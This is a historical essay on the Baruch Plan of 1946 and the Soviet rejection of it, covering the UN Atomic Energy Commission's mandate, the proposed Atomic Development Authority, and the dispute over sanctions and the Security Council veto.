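# The Soviet Rejection of the Baruch Plan: Veto, Sanctions and Sequencing

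## What was being negotiated at the United Nations in 1946?

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, presented it on 14 June 1946 to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (the Commission), a twelve-state body the UN had created that January. He proposed an international Authority that would own or manage all work that could lead to a bomb. Once the controls were running, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. A state that broke the agreement would face punishment, which no great power could veto.

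The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Five days after Baruch spoke, it proposed its own treaty, which would have banned atomic weapons first and left how to enforce the ban for later. The two governments never resolved their differences, and by the time the talks stopped in November 1949, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

### A lead that would not last

In the summer of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs and the factories to make more. Britain and Canada had taken part in the wartime project and knew much of what had been learned. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had helped direct American war research, estimated in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces the American proposals of 1946 to their view that only international agreements could provide security after that. In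 a policy paper published by the U.S. State Department, officials concluded that because American pre-eminence would wane, the United States should lead the way to an agreement before other countries had bombs.

It was hard to decide what such an agreement should forbid, because a reactor and a bomb run on the same reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. In a reactor this goes on at a steady rate, while in a bomb it multiplies out of control in about a millionth of a second. Natural uranium will not explode, because less than one per cent of it is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. A country that wants a bomb can separate out the uranium-235, or it can put uranium in a reactor, where some of the other uranium turns into plutonium, and extract the plutonium chemically. Either way it starts with much the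 same mines, refineries and plants that a civilian power programme would use.

According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for a committee of the US House of Representatives, one principle of President Truman's atomic policy of October 1945 was that the first steps in producing nuclear material, and some of the later ones, are the same for peaceful and military purposes. Another was that only uranium and thorium ores could be used, and that rich deposits were few but poorer ones were spread over much of the world.

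So a treaty that only outlawed bombs would have left every country free to build most of what a bomb requires. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb. A country that seized a working plant could have one in twelve months, or sooner if it had made secret preparations.

### The Commission and its mandate

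The UN General Assembly set out the Commission's duties in its first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, passed on 24 January 1946. Every member of the Security Council had a seat on the Commission, and so did Canada, even in years when it was not on the Council. In 1946 the twelve members were the Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), its six elected members (Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland), and Canada.

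The Commission had no power to act on anything. Its job was to study the problem and make proposals:

- for the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends;
- for enough control of atomic energy to ensure that states used it only peacefully;
- for the elimination of atomic weapons, and other weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
- for effective safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that complied against those that cheated.

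Under the resolution, work on the four tasks should proceed "by separate stages", with the success of each stage building the world's confidence before the next one began. The Commission sent its reports to the Security Council, which was to direct it "in matters affecting security". On those matters, the Commission was also accountable to the Council.

Diplomats had settled both the stages and the tie to the Council a month earlier, in Moscow.

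### The Moscow bargain of December 1945

Western governments drafted most of the mandate. On 15 November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued a joint declaration in Washington that called for a UN commission on atomic energy. The declaration, as printed in Hansard (1945), the record of the British Parliament, already contains the mandate's instruction to proceed "with the utmost despatch" and the opening of its list of tasks. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, took the idea to a meeting with his British and Soviet counterparts, Ernest Bevin and Vyacheslav Molotov. At that point the Americans intended the commission to answer to the General Assembly, as the British minister Lord Addison told the Commonwealth governments by cable on 19 December (Addison (1945), in *Addison to Commonwealth Government*).

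Byrnes circulated his paper at the end of the 18 December session. Two days later his delegation added a final paragraph, according to an editor's note in the U.S. State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Third Formal Session* (1945). The addition was almost certainly the sentence on stages, judging by what Byrnes later told Molotov.

Molotov replied on 22 December, agreeing that the General Assembly should set up the commission but asking that it be attached to the Security Council and work "under its direction". The wording of his amendments is in the U.S. State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session* (1945).

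The ministers debated this at the Kremlin at noon the next day. The U.S. State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) shows that Byrnes immediately agreed to the commission reporting to the Council but objected to the word "direction". He said the commission could only make recommendations, and he feared people would argue that it could not act without positive orders from the Council. He also asked for the sentence on stages, which he said came from the declaration of Truman, Attlee and King. Molotov called that a new suggestion he would have to consider, and returned to the Council's role. He read out Article 24 of the UN Charter, which gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, and asked how the ministers would explain to the Assembly that they had bypassed the Council. Bevin proposed letting the Council send the commission special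 instructions on security "in appropriate cases", and Byrnes accepted. Molotov held to his main point, and the ministers postponed the question.

That afternoon Byrnes took the matter to Stalin. Stalin told him that the Soviet government had accepted nine-tenths of the American proposal and had asked for only one-tenth of its own. He asked what was wrong with putting the commission under the Council. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the two men ended by agreeing that little of substance divided them and that Byrnes and Molotov could settle the drafting.

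The text that the ministers published on 27 December includes both clauses. Its clause on the Council is firmer than Bevin's formula, because it says the Council "shall issue directions" in matters affecting security, while Bevin's would only have authorised it to do so. The sentence on stages went in as Byrnes had asked. The result was in effect a bargain, since the Soviet side accepted work by stages and the American side accepted the clause on the Council, though neither had proposed what it accepted. But no minister offered one clause in exchange for the other in the talks of 23 December.

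The January resolution used the text unchanged. The UN General Assembly adopted it by 47 votes to none, with four members not voting. The Soviet delegate welcomed it as "the first important act of the joint efforts of the United Nations", according to a report held by the National Library of New Zealand.

The good feeling depended in part on how little the two clauses settled, and the later quarrels over the veto and the order of steps both start from them. On a plain reading, the "stages" are stages of the Commission's own work. Time's *International Safety in a Package*, an American press report on the Moscow conference, took them to be the four tasks in the order listed, each to be completed before the next began. That would have put the elimination of weapons ahead of inspection, which is close to what the Soviet Union proposed six months later. But in June Baruch cited the same sentence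 as authority for a control system that would come into force in steps, with the United States handing over its atomic activities as each step was reached. He also held that punishment for violators was "implicit in the Moscow statement", though the mandate does not mention punishment. The Soviet Union had a text that placed the security aspects of atomic energy under a body in which it held a veto.

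### How the Security Council voted

Article 27 of the Charter sets the Council's voting rule. In 1946 the Council had eleven members with one vote each, and any decision needed seven votes in favour. Those votes could come from any members on questions of procedure, but on everything else they had to include the concurring votes of all five permanent members. This gave each permanent member a veto, so a proposal with ten supporters failed if the eleventh state was a permanent member and voted against it.

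Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. This rule does not apply to enforcement, so a permanent member could veto sanctions against itself.

At Byrnes's request, the Council was to approve the Commission's rules of procedure "as a procedural matter", which meant that any seven votes would suffice and no member could veto them. This was a minor exception, and the Soviet Union could still veto substantive decisions in the Council. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says the choice between Assembly and Council "was no mere procedural difference", because most Assembly members leaned towards the United States and no member had a veto there.

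The veto mattered less in the negotiation itself, because the plan would have taken the form of a treaty, and a government that objected could decline to ratify it, whoever had supervised the drafting. The veto would have mattered more once a treaty was in force and someone had to decide whether a great power had broken it.

### An Authority that would own the dangerous work

While the UN was setting up its Commission, Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to lead a committee on what the United States should propose there. The committee included Bush, Conant, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. It appointed a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power corporation. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's scientific expert, and the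 board also included industrial executives. The resulting study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, reached Byrnes on 17 March 1946. Baruch disliked being constrained by a document that was already public, but he eventually adopted its control system largely unchanged and set it out point by point in his speech.

The obvious way to control atomic energy, letting each country run its own plants under inspection, would have given inspectors a very hard job because the same plants serve both peaceful and military purposes. A national uranium plant would have been legal, so inspectors would have had to account for what went in and what came out, year after year, and then judge what the government meant to do with it.

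The consultants proposed a new owner for the plants, an Atomic Development Authority that would in effect be a world corporation of scientists and managers. It would take over the dangerous activities, meaning those that could lead to a bomb. In Baruch's version it would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant that made fissile material in dangerous quantities, and own what those plants produced. Although the Authority was meant to abolish atomic explosives, it alone could do research on them, because Baruch reasoned that an agency that did not lead the field would not recognise misuse.

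Nations and their citizens could do everything else under licence. This covered research other than on explosives, research reactors, the radioactive tracers used in medicine and science, and "to some extent" the production of power. For these uses the Authority would lease out denatured material, which is fissile material mixed to make it hard to use in a bomb. Baruch warned that the public had overestimated the safety denaturing gave. He also conceded that the line between dangerous and safe work was "not hard and fast" and would need constant review as the science changed. In practice, for as long as the treaty lasted, the Authority would have had a large say in how much of its atomic industry a country could run itself.

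Under the consultants' scheme, only the Authority could lawfully run a plant that made fissile material, so inspectors could treat any national plant of that kind as a violation without having to prove its purpose. Baruch called this "an unambiguous danger signal". The rule helped only if someone saw the plant. To guard against hidden plants, the scheme relied on the Authority's control of the ore, which Baruch called "a keystone of the plan", and on free access for its staff, who would be surveying and prospecting in every country anyway.

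A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. Baruch wanted plants and stockpiles spread around the world so that no one country would hold them all. A seizure would at least be visible, and other governments would then have about the twelve months he estimated, perhaps less, to respond. The consultants deliberately did not say how those governments should respond, because they did not want to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch filled that gap with punishments. Under the report's plan, control would come in steps, with American knowledge and plants passing to the Authority along the way.

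### Dates

The main events, most of them from the chronology in Wu, are these:

- 6 August 1945: the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.
- 15 November 1945: Truman, Attlee and King issue their declaration in Washington.
- 27 December 1945: the three foreign ministers publish the Moscow agreement.
- 24 January 1946: the General Assembly creates the Commission.
- March 1946: the State Department releases the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and Truman appoints Baruch.
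- 14 June 1946: Baruch presents the American plan.
- 19 June 1946: Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet draft convention.
- 31 December 1946: the Commission sends its first report to the Security Council.
- March 1947: the Council refers the question back to the Commission.
- September 1947: the Commission issues its second report.
- May 1948: the Commission reports a stalemate.
- 29 August 1949: the Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb; Truman announces the test on 23 September.
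- November 1949: the talks stop.

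## Why did Baruch add punishment that no great power could block?

The consultants' system would warn the world when a government seized a plant, but Baruch thought that was not enough. He wanted the treaty to specify punishments in advance and to remove the veto in cases of atomic violations. Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the control plan, thought this was a mistake because a serious breach by a great power would mean war, whatever penalties the treaty listed.

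### A negotiator the Senate would trust

Truman named Baruch on 18 March 1946, the day after Acheson's committee sent its report to Byrnes. Baruch was 75 and had advised presidents of both parties. Wu attributes the appointment mainly to domestic politics. Congress was fighting over who should control atomic energy in the United States, many members were reluctant to share information, and the administration needed someone they would trust with the country's security. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once Baruch had assured the committee in writing that there would be no treaty or disclosures without safeguards, and no agreement of any kind without the consent of Congress.

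Baruch had therefore made promises about safeguards before he had a policy. Congress also required safeguards in the Atomic Energy Act it passed that summer, which barred the government from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that "effective and enforceable" international safeguards existed. A plan without enforcement provisions would have had trouble meeting that requirement.

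Baruch also wanted a policy of his own. According to the covering letter in the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Acheson's committee was meant only to prepare a study for the future American negotiator. The consultants regarded their work as a starting point. But once the report was public, Baruch feared that people would take it for settled policy and him for a "messenger boy". He was satisfied only after talks with Truman and Byrnes, who agreed to consider his views. Truman and Baruch later gave different accounts of how much power Baruch had.

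Baruch asked Acheson's committee and the consultants to stay on as advisers. They declined, partly because they wanted to remain free to oppose him. His own team came mostly from business and included the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, the mining engineer Fred Searls, and Herbert Swope. Hancock opposed keeping the consultants on, even under the State Department, because he thought scientists carried the inflexibility of their field into politics. The two groups met several times that spring but never worked as a single team.

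Baruch's team was worrying about enforcement before he formally took up the post on 6 April. He may also have added punishments partly out of pride, to have something of his own to propose.

### A warning, and then what?

On 5 April Robert Oppenheimer went through the consultants' report with Baruch's team. According to Hancock's notes, published by the U.S. State Department, Oppenheimer thought the proposed system "entirely incompatible" with the existing Soviet system. He still favoured making an honourable offer, to find out whether the Soviet Union was willing to cooperate. He also seemed to Hancock to have great faith that Americans would act quickly if another country broke the rules.

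Hancock did not share this view. Everyone had known before the war that Germany and Japan were rearming, he wrote, yet the United States had not prepared, and he thought it would not have gone to war even if the rearmament had been officially confirmed. He also doubted that Americans would find it easy to attack a country with atomic bombs merely for breaking an agreement. He called this "the crux of the issue before us".

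The consultants' scheme relied on a danger signal, and Baruch objected that a signal protects nobody unless governments respond to it. A warning would not deter a government from seizing a plant if that government expected the others to argue for a year and then accept the result rather than fight. Baruch therefore wanted governments to commit themselves to a response before a crisis came.

Acheson gave the fullest statement of his case on 2 November, when he spent three hours explaining his views to John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the General Assembly. The U.S. State Department published Ross's record of the conversation. By then the negotiations were going badly and Acheson had some hindsight, but his argument did not depend on it.

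Acheson argued that no sanction against a state could be automatic. A marshal or sheriff can enforce the law within a country, but no such officer has authority over states, so each government would have to decide whether to act. The violator everyone in the United States had in mind was the Soviet Union, not a small country. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, he predicted, the world would divide almost at once into two blocs of roughly equal strength, and there would be war. That was already the situation without a treaty. The forces that the Charter envisaged for the Security Council would be no use against a major power. He called talk of enforcement "paper talk" and said that Baruch had led the United States into an insoluble problem by insisting on it.

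Acheson also compared atomic energy with the opium trade. Opium treaties targeted individuals, whom governments could punish. The violators of an atomic treaty would be governments, and no one could expect them to police themselves.

All of this is strong evidence against the idea that a treaty clause could make punishment certain. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that a clause might make a hesitant government somewhat more likely to act. Hancock had raised the difficulty an American president would face in asking Congress for a response, and asking would be easier if the treaty named the seizure of a plant as a crime. Acheson left some room for this claim, saying that the United States should have a treaty if it would help a little, and that an enforcement system should be set up but not relied on too heavily. He and Baruch disagreed about how much a promise of punishment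 was worth, and so how much trouble with the Soviet Union it justified.

It was also unclear what force the United States could use to punish a violator. The Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and by the end of June about three million remained in all the armed services, according to figures in Wu. Many Americans looked to the atomic bomb to compensate for the smaller forces. Under Baruch's plan the United States would eventually have given up the bomb, and any punishment of a great power would then have depended on shrinking armies.

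### What the commanders advised, and when Truman agreed

On 24 May Baruch wrote to seven senior commanders, including Dwight Eisenhower, Chester Nimitz and Carl Spaatz, to ask how to control atomic energy and how to outlaw war.

One of the seven was Admiral William Leahy, the President's chief of staff, whose reply came close to Baruch's position. He wanted an agreement that outlawed using atomic bombs except in retaliation against a state that had used them unlawfully. A majority of the Security Council would have to authorise the retaliation. He acknowledged that this meant repealing the veto "on this one particular problem" and that other governments would be hard to persuade. But he believed that only fear of punishment would make people want to obey such a treaty, so it had to be automatic and certain.

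Leahy wanted to punish the use of a bomb, whereas Baruch wanted to punish much earlier steps, including possessing the material to make one. Leahy also assumed that someone would still have bombs to retaliate with, while Baruch intended to dispose of the American ones.

Leahy answered that he knew of no short cut to outlawing war. Baruch had wanted to take up disarmament in general, and his speech to the Commission still reflected this. He said that before a country gave up its winning weapons, it needed a guarantee against other weapons too, and "against war itself". Yet the measures he proposed dealt only with atomic energy, and State Department officials wanted to keep it that way. In late June, Doyle advised Acheson that it would be "clearly unwise" to branch out into the whole field of disarmament (*Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, 1946). He thought it unwise for the time being even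 to take up enforcement, which Baruch had already proposed publicly.

Truman seems to have made up his mind before the commanders replied. The State Department's *United States policy at the United Nations* lists papers broadly in order of date. It places a memorandum from Baruch to Truman before one from Truman to Baruch, whose file number suggests a date of 7 June, and the replies from Leahy, Nimitz and Eisenhower after both. If that order is right, Baruch did not get the veto clause from the commanders, though their advice may have strengthened his confidence in it.

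Other governments had little notice of what Baruch would propose. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, was in New York for the Commission's first meeting. Two days before the meeting, he reported "great secrecy" about Baruch's statement, from which he expected to learn how far the United States would adopt the Lilienthal plan (Evatt (1946), in *Evatt to Chifley*).

Truman endorsed the result in public on 20 June. When a reporter asked whether he had directed Baruch to use the Acheson report, he replied that Baruch had stated American policy "at the direction of the President" and said that he endorsed all its provisions (Truman (1946), in *The President's News Conference*). Another reporter asked whether the position was open to negotiation, and Truman said that there would be negotiation and that "we may reach an agreement". Baruch had likewise offered his plan as a basis for discussion,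 so the veto clause was not yet an ultimatum, at least in form.

### What Baruch asked for on 14 June

Baruch told the Commission that the public wanted "an international law with teeth in it". He proposed that the treaty set "condign punishments", meaning ones that fitted the offence, and treat violations as international crimes. These penalties were also one of the conditions for ending American bomb production, so the United States would not give up its weapons under a treaty without them.

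The speech, as Atomic Archive reproduces it, names five violations:

- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- illegally possessing, or separating, atomic material suitable for a bomb;
- seizing a plant or other property that belonged to the Authority or that it had licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
- creating or operating a dangerous project without a licence from the Authority, or in breach of one.

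The list runs from atomic attack to obstruction. Anyone could recognise a bomb exploding or troops occupying a plant, but wilful interference would be harder to identify. A government that held up an inspector's travel papers for a month might be hiding something or just be slow, and somebody would have to decide which.

Baruch did not specify the punishments. He said they should be as serious "as the nations may wish" and as immediate and certain as possible, which left negotiators to choose between a trade embargo and a war. He suggested that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible, on the principles the Allies were then applying to German leaders at Nuremberg. This would have partly answered Acheson's later point about opium, since the offenders would be persons rather than states. But the Allies could try the German leaders because they had already defeated and occupied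 Germany. Other governments would probably have had to win a war against a great power that broke the atomic treaty before they could arrest its leaders.

Baruch said the UN Charter allowed a state to be punished only if all five great powers agreed. He asked for an exception for atomic energy alone: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He did not say which body would decide on a punishment, or by how many votes. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* interprets him as favouring a simple majority. If the decision had stayed with the Security Council without the veto, the Charter would still have required seven votes out of eleven.

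His description of the Charter was accurate for action by the Council, but it left out Article 51. That article preserves the right of states to defend themselves, alone or together, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. States do not need a Council vote first, so a country hit by an atomic bomb could have fought back with its allies even if the Soviet Union or another permanent member vetoed Council action. Governments could also decide on their own to stop trading with a violator.

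But the Charter left a gap between a violation and an attack. Of the acts on Baruch's list, only the use of a bomb was plainly an armed attack. A government that seized a plant on its own territory had attacked nobody, so other states had no clear right to use force against it, and a veto could stop the Council from authorising them to. The gap would last as long as the violator needed to make its bombs, which was also when force would do the most good.

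The speech got a warm reception, and most of the American press approved. TIME's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Gromyko praised the speech's writing and delivery but declined to comment on its substance.

### The memorandum of 12 July

The American delegation returned to the question on 12 July, in the third of three memoranda explaining its plan. This memorandum, on the Authority's relations with the rest of the United Nations, contained a second way of closing the gap.

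The American delegation argued that atomic weapons had changed the meaning of "armed attack", and proposed that the treaty define the term to include certain steps in preparation for an atomic attack, as well as the attack itself. If a state took one of those steps, others could respond under Article 51 of the UN Charter without waiting for the Security Council.

Under the memorandum, the great powers would lose the veto only over enforcement of the treaty's rules on a weapon that all the parties had already agreed to outlaw. They would keep it on everything else the Council did. If a state could veto its own punishment, only its conscience would bind it to the treaty. The Americans maintained that the change left the principle of unanimity intact, because no state had to sign the treaty, and one that did would be giving its consent in advance.

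A better argument than the one from speed is that a party to a contract should not also judge whether it has broken it. This would hold even if a bomb took ten years to build, but it shows only that a violator should not be able to block its own punishment. The American proposal went further and took the veto away from all five powers, so that a permanent member could not protect an ally either.

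### Did a short warning require an end to the veto?

In the speech, Baruch argued mostly that other states would have too little time for a long discussion, since they would get about twelve months' warning or less. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. He therefore concluded that no state should be able to veto punishment.

For the treaty to protect anyone, other governments would have to detect a violation, agree on a response and carry it out before the violator had bombs. Removing the veto could speed up only the agreement, which on Baruch's own figures was not obviously the main source of delay. A council of eleven can debate and vote within days. Even if secret preparation cut Baruch's twelve months to three, most of that time would go on finding out what had happened and moving forces. Baruch also remarked that no nation would presumably start a war with a single bomb, which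 would give the others more time.

A veto ends the matter as soon as the Security Council votes, so governments that wanted to act would know at once that they could not do so through the Council. The danger is delay before the vote, because they could spend weeks looking for wording that the objecting power would accept. Removing the veto would save those weeks, but they would still have to persuade seven members, some of whom might be afraid of the violator.

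If speed mattered most, the treaty could have dispensed with the vote. The parties could have agreed in advance that once a state seized a plant, any of the others might act against it. That would have been quicker than majority voting and would have left the Council's rules unchanged. The July memorandum came close to this in its use of Article 51. By the autumn, according to what Acheson told Ross, Swope was sick of the dispute over sanctions and the veto, and Baruch's staff hoped to get out of it by reading Article 51 as an obligation to defend others as well as a right. Acheson's account is second-hand, and he disliked the veto clause, but it suggests that some of the people who had introduced the clause no longer thought it indispensable. Acheson did not think this reading of Article 51 very important, because it would have given governments permission to act and he doubted that they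 would.

A serious drawback of a right to act in advance is that each state would decide for itself whether a violation had occurred. That might be tolerable when troops had openly occupied a plant. But wilful interference, or a laboratory that might or might not need a licence, would be more ambiguous, and a government could call it a violation as a pretext for war. A collective decision would guard against that, and it could also commit other countries to joining an embargo, which a right to act could not. These were good reasons for a vote without a veto on ambiguous violations, though they had little to do with speed.

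The treaty could have granted a right to act at once when a plant was seized and required a vote when the facts were in dispute. A state accused in a disputed case would then have had to accept the majority's judgement, and in 1946 the United States could usually count on a majority.

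## Why did the Soviet Union refuse to give up its veto?

The Soviet Union said it was willing to punish states that broke an atomic treaty, but it would not let the rest of the Security Council order the punishment over a Soviet objection. Andrei Gromyko, its representative on the Commission, argued that the United Nations depended on agreement among the five great powers, and that the Charter had already made the Council responsible for dealing with threats to peace. The veto also mattered in practice because the Soviet Union could count on at most one other vote in a Council of eleven. Without the veto, it would have lost almost any vote on which the United States felt strongly.

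### Gromyko's case for unanimity

Gromyko rejected the American memorandum of 12 July outright at a closed committee session on 24 July. According to a summary of his speech in the Otago Daily Times, *Russia Rejects Plan* (1946), he held that the Security Council already had full power to control atomic energy and should take all the final decisions. He also said that an independent Authority was incompatible with the Charter, because the UN rested on the sovereignty of its members and the Americans wanted to take atomic energy out of national hands. Wu quotes him as saying that it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members.

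The reasoning behind "fatal" was probably that only war could force a great power to comply, and the veto prevented the UN from going to war against any of the five permanent members. A Council that could vote for sanctions against the Soviet Union might turn into an alliance against it, and the Soviet Union would then have little reason to stay a member.

Some delegates had thought the Soviet proposals left punishment to each government within its own borders. Gromyko corrected them on 31 July, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946). The Soviet plan assumed that the Council would take international action and, if necessary, impose sanctions. So by the end of July both sides wanted the Council to punish violators, but they disagreed about whether a permanent member could block the punishment.

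On 14 December the General Assembly unanimously resolved that the control system should stand "within the framework of the Security Council", which gave Gromyko a new text to cite. The Commission's draft report, which followed the American proposals, placed the control agency within the United Nations but did not mention the Council's framework, and Gromyko objected to this on 30 December. He also said the veto proposals amounted to a revision of the Charter, according to a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946).

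The Assembly's resolution gave him only half of what he needed. The same sentence, reprinted in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), also provides that the control organs would derive their powers and status from the treaty that created them. A treaty could therefore have given them powers of their own within the Council's framework. The Assembly had left open much the same question as the foreign ministers had in Moscow a year earlier.

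The charge about revising the Charter was also weaker than it sounded, because the five powers could have promised one another not to use the veto in atomic cases without changing Article 27. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who wrote a history of the postwar arms negotiations, thought the American proposal did not legally affect the veto established by the Charter, but did conflict with the Charter's underlying idea that the great powers would remain united. In his view, it looked to Moscow like "a U.S. decision to attack the underlying basis of postwar settlements".

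Gromyko was least convincing on how the Council would punish a permanent member. At the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947), on 14 February, he agreed that violators "should not be left unpunished" and insisted that the Council had the means to punish them. He called the claim that unanimity could prevent this "absolutely groundless" and suggested that only naive people would believe it. He did not explain what would happen if the violator was a permanent member and vetoed the punishment.

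Gromyko made a better point in the same speech when he complained that the American clause assumed from the start that the great powers were the most likely violators. This was true, and the Americans had the Soviet Union in mind. But Gromyko said he favoured control, and every system of control assumes that some member may cheat.

Baruch told the other delegates on 27 December that only would-be violators wanted a veto. Gromyko called such remarks "light-minded". They were unfair, because a government that expected a hostile majority to accuse it falsely would also want a veto.

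### How the votes fell

The voting record gives that fear some support. On 19 June 1946, the day Gromyko presented the Soviet draft convention, the representatives of Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China and Mexico announced that their governments approved of Baruch's proposals. The American ambassador in Moscow reported to Washington that the Soviet press carried the news two days later (Smith (1946), in *501.BC Atomic/6–2246*). Counting the United States, seven of the Commission's twelve members backed the proposals. The Commission's rules, adopted two weeks later, let a majority of the members decide everything.

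The majority had grown by 30 December, when the Commission adopted its first report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, written for the New York Herald Tribune, Peter Kihss (1946) called the result a triumph for the American plan.

The Security Council divided in much the same way. At one meeting Australia's Evatt proposed inviting Canada, then not a Council member, because of its special interest in atomic energy. Gromyko wanted to postpone the decision, but the Council approved the invitation by nine votes to one, with even Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Council adopted another resolution on atomic energy by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining, according to the U.S. State Department. With nine votes, the United States could have lost two supporters and still had the seven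 needed for a decision.

What followed the vote on Canada probably mattered more than the tally. Gromyko claimed that the veto applied to the decision. A second cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations describes how the chairman ruled that the question was procedural and invited Canada to sit down. If the great powers had given up the veto only in atomic cases, somebody would have had to decide which cases were atomic. The Soviet Union had reason to expect to lose those rulings as well.

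These votes do not show that the other governments simply did as Washington told them. Mexico drafted its own veto clause. Several delegations looked for wording that would have the same effect without using the word "veto", and the Dutch delegate suggested voting on the veto clauses separately but later dropped the idea. Wu notes that the majority accepted almost all of the American plan, and that this may indicate how much influence the United States had as a rising power and the only country with atomic weapons.

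Voting for a report also carried little risk, whereas voting for war with the Soviet Union would have been very dangerous, above all for countries within reach of its army. Some of the nine might have refused. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would very probably have lost a vote declaring it in breach of the treaty, and probably one on an embargo, but the result of a vote on war is much harder to predict.

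### What the United States had wanted in 1945

The American reply, set out in the memorandum of 12 July, was that states would accept the exception to the veto freely and that the exception covered only atomic energy.

The Commission's report strengthened the first half of this reply by recommending that the control system start only after the states necessary to its success had ratified the treaty. The Soviet Union was obviously one of those states, so it could have stopped the scheme by refusing to ratify. This answers the complaint that others were imposing the scheme on it, but does little to reassure a government that would have to live under the treaty for decades without knowing who would sit on the Council.

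A veto exception limited to "atomic energy alone" would still have covered a lot. Under the memorandum, the Authority would have made administrative decisions and dealt with less serious breaches itself. The Council could have enforced those decisions as procedural matters, on which no member had a veto. Serious violations would have gone to the Council under the new exception. A permanent member would thus have had no veto at any level over a system that extended to its mines, its laboratories and perhaps its power supply.

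The United States had itself insisted on a veto when the Charter was written. Ruth Russell, a historian of American policy at the UN whom Wu quotes, describes how American experts tried for a long time to find a voting formula that would let the Council override at least one permanent member. The Western powers knew that a veto "placed a premium on inaction" just when the great powers disagreed most. Every formula failed because the administration would not let anyone order American forces into an unknown future action without American consent. Officials also assumed that Congress would never give up so much authority to an untried organisation. On 7 June 1945, at the San Francisco conference, the United States joined the Soviet Union, Britain and China in a public statement on how the Council would vote.

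A year later Baruch proposed that the United States give up its veto in atomic cases, although his government had refused to give it up in general. Congress did not seem to mind. Two days before his speech, Baruch briefed the Senate's atomic energy committee, whose members appeared to welcome the plan.

Wu thinks the bomb itself probably caused the change. The governments had finished the Charter before Hiroshima, and Baruch told the Commission that there was no adequate defence against the new weapon. That was a fair reason to reconsider the voting rule, but it did not answer the 1945 objection, because a vote to punish an atomic violation might have committed American troops to the kind of unknown action that the administration had feared.

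The United States had less reason to worry about losing the veto in 1946 because it expected to be in the majority. The proposed rule was the same for all five powers, but the Soviet Union would have lost far more under it than the United States.

### A seized plant, with the veto and without it

While the consultants were drafting the Acheson-Lilienthal report, one of the people involved imagined how a violation might go. The ruler of "Ruritania" decides to cheat, and his soldiers push the Authority's multinational staff out of a plant on his territory. The other member countries ask what has happened to their inspectors and get no satisfactory answer. They then go to war with conventional weapons, without holding a vote, and their aircraft attack the plant first.

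The dispute over the veto was about violations by a large country such as the Soviet Union. Suppose the treaty is in full force, the United States has disposed of its bombs, and the Authority runs a plutonium plant in the Urals. Soviet troops then occupy the plant and expel the staff, and Moscow says some of the staff were spies.

1. **Discovery.** The Authority loses contact with its staff and knows within hours that something is wrong. The voting rule makes no difference here.

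2. **Report.** Under the scheme that the Commission adopted in December 1946, the Authority notifies the parties to the treaty, the General Assembly and the Security Council. It can do this whether or not the Soviet Union has a veto, so every government soon knows that Soviet troops hold the plant.

3. **A demand to withdraw.** The Council can first try to settle the matter peacefully. A party to a dispute has no vote at that stage, so even under the existing rule seven other members could recommend that the Soviet Union give the plant back. The Soviet Union might deny that there was a dispute in the Charter's sense and try to vote anyway. It could in any case ignore the recommendation.

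4. **Sanctions.** Suppose the Council now votes nine to one for an embargo, with Poland abstaining. With the veto, the embargo fails, and each government decides for itself whether to stop trading with the Soviet Union. Without the veto it passes, and the Charter obliges every UN member to carry it out. The Soviet Union calls the vote illegal.

5. **Force.** With the veto, the Council cannot authorise an attack on the plant. Governments that want to attack must argue that seizing a plant counts as an armed attack, as the American memorandum of July had proposed to write into the treaty. Without the veto, seven members can authorise force. But in December 1946 the General Assembly was still asking the Council to speed up the creation of the armed forces that the Charter had promised it. In practice the American and British governments would have had to send their own forces in either case.

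6. **The result.** Either the Soviet Union backs down or the war begins. It backs down if it believes that the others will fight and that it would lose, and its estimate depends mostly on their armies, their aircraft and their nerve. A resolution of the Council might change the estimate a little.

The two rules differ only at the fourth and fifth steps. There they affect what other governments are required or allowed to do, but have almost no effect on what those governments are able to do.

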